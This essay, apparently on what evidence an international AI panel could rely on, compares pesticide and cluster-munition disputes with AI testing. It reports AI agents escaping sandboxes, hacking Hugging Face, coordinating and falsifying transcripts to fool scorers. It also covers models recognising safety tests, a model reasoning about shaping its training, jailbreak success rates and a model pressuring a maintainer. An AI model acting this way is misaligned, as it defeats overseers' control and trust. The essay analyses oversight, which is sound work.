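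EFSA's critics objected that outsiders could not check its work. The assessment behind its decision named no authors, and most of the references were blacked out in the published version. Andreas Kortenkamp, a toxicologist at Brunel University London, told Nature that he could not always follow EFSA's reasoning and had traced one conclusion to a conference call, according to BioEd Online's *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk*. José Tarazona of EFSA replied that the process was "very transparent". The European system and IARC's usually disagree less than this. Tarazona and colleagues found that the two gave equivalent classifications to 29 of the 53 pesticides both had assessed, and that the European classification was stricter slightly more often than IARC's.

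If an AI panel used only public evidence, it could still cite the test results that developers publish with their models, much as IARC used published summaries of company experiments. But it could not use confidential results, which may be the best evidence on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the panel accepted those results in confidence, governments would have to trust a finding that their own scientists could not check.

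Pesticide regulators can accept company data more safely than an AI panel could, because the law requires manufacturers to run a set list of experiments by standard methods and hand over the full reports. A developer that volunteers data to an AI panel can choose which tests to run and which results to share.

The panel could reasonably accept confidential evidence if it kept findings based on that evidence separate from findings based on public sources. For each confidential finding, it should name the members who read the data and publish the test's basic figures. It should also say whether its conclusion would change without the confidential material. If EFSA had done this for glyphosate, readers could have judged how much the five extra studies mattered.

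An AI panel also needs to distinguish hazard from risk. If testers switch off a model's safeguards and get an explanation of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, that is evidence of a hazard. The risk depends on how often people get such answers from the released version and whether they can act on them. A government institute that tests for the hazard and a company that tests for the risk may seem to contradict each other when both are right.

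### Counting duds in Lebanon

Test results can mislead even when nobody has hidden or falsified them. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In February 2007 Norway launched talks on a treaty to ban the weapons, and more than 90 countries joined. Some wanted to exempt bomblets with a backup fuse that destroys them if they do not explode on impact, or any type that failed less than 1% of the time.

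Supporters of an exemption pointed to the Israeli-made M85, which most experts considered the most reliable bomblet of its kind. Britain fired more than 100,000 of them in Iraq in 2003 and assumed that 0.74% would fail. Norway had bought the M85 too, after manufacturers showed it test results with failure rates as low as 1%, according to Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and campaigned for the treaty.

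For *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern checked these figures in southern Lebanon, where Israel had used the weapon in 2006. King was a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research establishment and Østern for Norwegian People's Aid. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the study. Israel had not released its firing records, so the researchers counted the empty casings and bases left on the ground to work out how many bomblets had fallen. Each shell had carried 49 bomblets and left behind one casing and one base. Mine-clearance teams searched for duds on and below the surface.

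They identified 19 places where Israel had used the M85, studied six of them in detail and obtained firm figures for three.

| Site | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Aytarun, first site | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Near Aytarun, second site | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

At the other sites the researchers could say only that the rate was well above 1%. They also left shells that had not opened properly out of their failure rates. Three of these at Bafliyah had left another 43 duds, and counting them would have raised that site's rate to 25%.

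The researchers learned of these sites from reports of duds, so the sample would have missed any place where every bomblet exploded. They did not claim to have found an average for Lebanon, but the selection cannot easily explain such a large gap. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, a shell of 49 would leave six or more duds about once in 100,000 firings. Bomblets from one shell share the same ground and spin, so their failures are not fully independent, but the researchers found similar rates at all three sites.

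The Norwegian military's own tests show how the low figures came about. In 2006 it fired 9,408 M85 bomblets onto flat, hard gravel, and 104 of them, or 1.1%, failed. Hard ground sets off the main fuse so reliably that the backup was needed only 35 times, and it failed nine of those times. Without any backup, the failure rate would have been only 1.4%. The low rate therefore mostly reflected the hard ground, and the test gave little evidence about the backup, which was supposed to justify an exemption. In war, bomblets also land in soft soil and olive trees, and tired gun crews make mistakes.

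Some advocates of the M85 used a more flattering measure, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which left out duds whose fuses had not armed. When Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds in a concrete mixer to imitate rough handling, 19.4% of the M85s exploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Dangerous dud rate*.

The study came out in December 2007, as governments met in Vienna to discuss the treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which they adopted the following May, bans the M85 and has no exemption based on failure rates. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) states that the study informed the negotiations. The charity published the study, so this is an account of its own work, and Norway and Austria had already stopped using their M85s. But the study did address the exact exemption under discussion. The charity reissued it after Lithuania left the treaty, arguing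 that no newer bomblet changes the conclusions, but offered no field measurements of newer types to support that.

AI developers also rely on backup safeguards. A model may refuse most dangerous requests, while a separate program watches for the ones it answers. If testers use simple requests that the model nearly always refuses, they will rarely test the second safeguard, just as the M85's backup fuse was rarely needed on gravel. An AI panel should therefore ask how often each safeguard had to work alone, as well as how often the whole system failed. It should also check what a developer counts as a failure, since the developer could leave out harmful answers it considers too incomplete to be dangerous.

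Field evidence about AI will be harder to collect than it was in Lebanon, where researchers could calculate a failure rate because the casings showed how many bomblets had been fired. People who study AI incidents can count the harms that become known, but only the developer knows how many times people used the model or tried to misuse it. Developers could publish those totals without revealing anyone's conversations, and outsiders could then compare the rate of known failures with the rate in the company's tests.

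## What can outsiders test or measure for themselves?

Outsiders can check some claims about AI without a developer's help. Anyone can pay to use most commercial models, and anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model. Government testers can use some closed models before release. Developers also keep internal models that almost nobody else can examine.

| Access | What outsiders can test | What stays out of reach |
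|---|---|---|
| Public use of a closed model | How much help people get with the safeguards on, and how easily they can get round them | What the model could do with the safeguards off, and why it behaves as it does |
| Open weights | What the model can do without safeguards, its full written reasoning and its internal activity | How training produced its behaviour |
| Early access for governments | What a model can do before the public gets it, sometimes with safeguards off | Whatever the agreement with the developer leaves out |
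| Internal models | Almost nothing, unless the developer invites evaluators in | How much the models speed up AI research, and whether they have evaded control |

Claims about cyberattacks are the easiest to test, because an attack on a practice network either works or fails. To test claims about biological weapons, researchers need to watch people work in a laboratory. Claims about loss of control are the hardest to test, because they concern what a model would do in ordinary use, which differs from a test.

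### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Most biological tests put written questions to a model, but an attacker would also have to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

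All participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a type of virus not known to cause disease. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect.

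The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished that even a real doubling of the odds (nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of about five) had only a 36% chance of being statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not make virology easy for beginners, but poor evidence about trained biologists, who can tell when a model's answer is wrong, and about the much stronger models released since. The researchers also supplied the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

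The trial was also not fully independent of the developers. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for it and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders did not control the design. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers cannot switch these off, so the companies presumably agreed to it. Without the companies' help, a panel repeating the trial on closed models would have to leave the classifiers on. If the AI group then failed, the panel could not tell whether the model lacked the ability to help or the classifiers had blocked it.

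### Assessing Mythos from public evidence

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compiled what was publicly known about Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability two months after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguished finding a flaw in software from building an exploit (a working attack that uses the flaw), two skills that people often confuse.

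For exploits, the analysts combined about 15 sets of test results into one index and fitted a trend line through the models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an early version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

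The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so the number may have risen because the organisations searched much harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, after the maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear.

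The analysts never tested Mythos themselves. Four sets of tests accounted for much of the jump in the index, including one from Anthropic and one from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had access to the model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Without this outside access, the main finding would have rested on Anthropic's word.

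### Reading an open model's reasoning

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Researchers who run it on their own computers can read all of its written reasoning. Several American developers hide their models' reasoning from ordinary users or show them only a summary.

Højmark and Newman (2026) work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They came across the behaviour described in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* while reviewing transcripts from standard tests. In some of these, the model reasoned about how its actions might affect its later training, although the task mentioned neither training nor future models. For example, it reasoned that misbehaving now could make it more likely to misbehave later.

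In the examples Højmark and Newman published, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developer's goals. The worry is that a model with harmful goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that training would not change them. Højmark and Newman call the reasoning occasional, and their examples show that it happens but not how often it affects the model's behavior.

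They could not establish where it came from either. Their best guess is that it grew out of reasoning about what would earn reward during training. Checking this would require searching the training records, which Z.ai has but people who download the model do not. Højmark and Newman argue that evaluators need to study models throughout training, because that is when such reasoning could do the most damage.

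Another tester, the security firm Irregular, examined GLM-5.3's hacking ability with 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once and refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code remembered from training had helped the model. A high score on such a test may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar software. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular forbade it.

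Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's Claude models. They published this on the website of Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The conflict of interest matters less than it usually would, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it. Repeating the tests on Claude depends on access that Anthropic controls.

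### How well open models stand in for closed ones

If open-weight models follow closed ones at a steady interval, researchers can study recent frontier capabilities without the developers' permission. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, estimated to take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the network attack. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

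The gap between GLM-5.2 and closed models varies by skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rated the model's hacking ability as level with that of a closed model released in February 2026, but its overall ability as level with that of one from December 2025. UK AISI warned against drawing any conclusion about other capabilities from its cyber results, so they don't establish that the gap in biology is also four to seven months.

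UK AISI also cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match sudden jumps in capability such as Mythos. Test results for GLM-5.3 are mixed. It produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in one of Irregular's assessments, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. The scenarios were not identical, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the results make it hard to conclude that GLM-5.3 is nearly equal to GPT-6 Astra.

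Among findings from tests of open models, those about capability apply best to closed models. If an open model can complete an attack, the strongest closed models very probably can too, so the open model's capability is a minimum estimate of theirs. Findings about safeguards hardly apply, because a company that runs its own model can monitor users, block requests and close accounts, and it loses those options once it publishes the weights.

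Findings about tendencies fall somewhere in between. Irregular had already seen closed models rely on remembered code, which suggests that some tendencies come from methods that most developers share. The behavior Højmark and Newman found might be another of these, or it might be peculiar to how Z.ai trained one model. Researchers can study an open model to learn what to look for in a closed one, but they need access to the closed model to check for it.

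A group of middle-sized countries could pay to build a realistic simulated network and employ people who can interpret the results. Running the tests costs far less. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, and it made ten attempts per model.

### When a model recognises the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 60% of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.8% of tests, less than half the true rate. To correct for this, they would need to know how often the model recognised a test, but the model can do so without leaving a sign.

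The 60% figure is realistic. The group Neo Research tested several Chinese models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning. If they are right, this behaviour will become more common as models improve.

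The error can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI described how a model may recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the testers want it to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. It would then fail the test for a reason that might never arise in real use. By the end of one training process, the model's reasoning about tests and what testers want was so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

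Professional evaluators have run into the same limit. Apollo Research said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model was aware of being tested. Ivanov, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, pointed this out, citing Anthropic's documentation.

Tests of capability are less affected, at least when the model succeeds. A model cannot fake a working exploit, so a success is solid evidence whatever the model believed about its situation. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have held back or the testers may have set it up badly. An international panel could therefore state with some confidence that a model can do something dangerous, but should be much more careful about stating that it cannot or would not.

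### Estimating computing power from outside

For models they cannot use at all, outsiders often try to estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. More compute has generally meant a more capable model. The basic sum is simple:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 of them for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, the training takes about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

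Researchers can estimate the number of chips in several ways, including from manufacturers' sales. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. These figures help researchers estimate the world's total supply but do not show which model the chips trained.

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a single data centre could run from its power supply. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a data centre with 140 megawatts could run about 100,000. If the owner does not publish the power supply, analysts can estimate it roughly by counting the cooling units outside the building in satellite images, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Repeated images also show when construction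 finished.

All of these methods measure how much computing power a company could have used. The number of operations used to train a particular model depends on how long training ran and how the company divided its chips among training, experiments and paying customers. Epoch AI lists how long training runs last and how compute is divided among models as sources of uncertainty in its projections. If the developer in the example used a quarter of its chips to train the model, the total would fall from 3.5 × 10^26 operations to less than 10^26.

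Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations, many far less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic had also corrected a writer in March 2025, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025).

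Those two statements about Claude 3.7 Sonnet are at least consistent. At around $2 for an hour on an H100, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or about 2 × 10^25 operations at 40% of top speed. But outsiders cannot check the cost or Kaplan's figures for 2026. Some rules, including parts of the European Union's AI Act, apply only to models above a certain amount of compute, which gives developers a reason to prefer low numbers. Kaplan is still probably right about the direction of the error, because estimates that start from a company's capacity tend to be too high.

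A correct estimate would also reveal less about danger than it used to. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published figures, previously unavailable to outsiders, for how well its models predict text after the first stage. Kaplan compared such figures with scores on a general index of capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same prediction error, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, lower than o1.

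Compute estimates are better suited to broad claims, such as which countries and companies could train a frontier model. An international body that used them to rank individual models by danger would often be wrong.

### Early access in the United States

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control, as the focus of CAISI's work under its voluntary agreements with American developers.

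The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits its 30-day early-access scheme to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, as Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) also noted. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

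Little of this evidence has to be shared with anyone abroad. The benchmark is classified, confidentiality rules protect what developers submit, and officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". By contrast, CAISI published a 21-page assessment of China's GLM-5.2. An international panel that relied on what the American government publishes could end up with more detail on Chinese models than on the stronger American ones.

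### The June suspension

Ten days after the order, the US government showed that it could also cut off access. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

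Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for hacking. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm described the directive as the first known American use of export controls for this purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the letter. The government ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

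For those 18 days, independent researchers could not investigate the flaw that had caused the suspension, because the model was unavailable and the government's reasons were secret. British government testers would also have needed an American licence under the terms that Mayer Brown described.

A study that depends on a closed American model can therefore be cut short for reasons unrelated to the researchers. An international body can reduce that risk by keeping complete transcripts of its tests and running the same tests on an open-weight model, but it still couldn't run new tests on the closed model if it lost access.

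### What the AI security institutes share

Nine countries and the European Union set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The founders included the United States and Britain but not China. In the network's best-known joint work, several institutes run the same test on the same model, often in different languages, and compare how much the results depend on the testers' choices. This helps governments trust one another's measurements, but it gives members no right to the models or confidential results that another member gets from a developer.

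Pairs of institutes sometimes test a model together. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A joint assessment is more convincing than one from a single institute, and other governments could repeat this one once they had the weights.

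Joint tests of closed American models would be more valuable to institutes without their own access, such as Kenya's. They would also need the developer's consent and, after June, probably the Commerce Department's tolerance.

### Models that stay inside the company

The independent evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It interviewed staff and saw test results for unreleased models, measurements from training, and forecasts.

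METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. With less certainty, it attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace, a reading that no longer fits once the internal models are included.

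METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, in a passage reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything that mattered to its findings, and it listed the main kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. An international panel could cite METR's estimate without being able to repeat the calculation.

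## What can whistleblowers, courts and independent investigators supply?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The public record is unusually detailed. OpenAI published a technical report, METR examined the agents' reasoning, and California sued. Their accounts largely agree on what the agents did, but do not settle who at OpenAI understood the warning signs beforehand or how serious the company's other incidents were. Much of the evidence on those questions is in internal files, which outsiders rarely get unless an employee, a regulator or a court makes them public.

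### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments whose only outside connection was Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

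OpenAI set out the sequence of events in its technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training use Artifactory to leave one another notes and reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
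| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

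Hugging Face is the most independent witness, because it had its own records of the attack. It detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. When the companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the passwords and keys that OpenAI found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its investigation, which firmly establishes that the agents were OpenAI's. But Hugging Face's records could not show the agents' aims.

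### What METR could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents themselves. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

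About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.

According to KQED, OpenAI said in July that the models were looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym scored them. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but suspected that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for not using the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The difference matters because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

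The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them enough. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages, but parts of many transcripts were missing, so the collection covered a bit over 90% of the activity. An international inquiry could compare two sets of company records in the same way, though this would not reveal a gap the company had made in both.

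The agents had falsified some of the evidence. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contain such false entries. The ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but they acknowledged that subtler falsification would have been harder to detect. Investigators, who usually worry that a company might alter its files, also had to consider tampering by the AI system they were investigating.

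The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did, because the investigators could check the counts in several ways.

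OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and another episode on 19 July, when agents took over parts of OpenAI's research systems. The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies, and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

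OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report. The investigators quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private version, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

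Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Few investigators disclose this pressure, but any who need a company's permission have a reason to go easy on it.

METR has called for fuller investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by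 law if necessary.

### What California alleges

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

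OpenAI's own timeline gives the state some support. The company resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of Artifactory. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or its importance at the time, and it concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response. But the staff who dealt with the June alert had already linked the activity to an improvised message board. Internal emails could show whether those staff told anyone senior, which is the kind of question METR had agreed not to examine.

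California's complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta's office went further than OpenAI's admission when it described the attack on Hugging Face as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". The 80 cases are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out. They might include both agents that opened a forbidden website and agents that stole data. Until someone publishes a list, an international panel could cite the number only as something California says OpenAI told it.

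The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the state several times and has found no other incident as severe, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). A judge could settle part of this dispute fairly easily by comparing the state's questions with the company's answers.

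The complaint's agreement with the earlier reports is weaker confirmation than it seems. California drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures, and its figure of about 700 agents matches METR's, which came from OpenAI's data. OpenAI also used METR's findings in its own report. All three accounts of the number of agents therefore probably rest on OpenAI's records.

### Two disclosures in October 2026

NPR reported that two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, have described similar failures in which their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Two disclosures in October 2026 show how much the available evidence depends on who holds the records.

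The first came from the UK AI Security Institute. In July it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute wrote that no harm resulted.

The institute could rerun the scenario, which METR could not do. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This is much better evidence about the cause than a single transcript, because it makes simple ignorance an unlikely explanation. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test, so the improvement may not carry over to real use.

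Anthropic published its own assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because a government body had also examined the event, the public did not have to rely on the company alone. The institute was not neutral either, since it had set up the test that went wrong.

Anthropic alone made the second disclosure, on 9 October. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

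In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Unlike Hugging Face, the police had no reason to investigate. They had the evidence, but only Anthropic could have told them that an AI model had written the tip.

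### Reports that the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

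The Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the European market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the hacking, so its duty to report the July attack may have depended on the smaller role of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

An international body could not demand these reports. The Commission must protect the trade secrets in them, though it may share confidential material with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements. The UN's AI panel is not a regulator, so it would have to wait for the Commission to publish something, and the Act sets no deadline for publication.

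California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California State Assembly described as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

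KQED concluded that OpenAI therefore did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face, but this is arguable. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It makes an exception for tests designed to bring out such behaviour, but the exception may not apply here because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

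Even a reported incident would not reach an international body directly. California officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The text does not list foreign governments or international organisations as recipients, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

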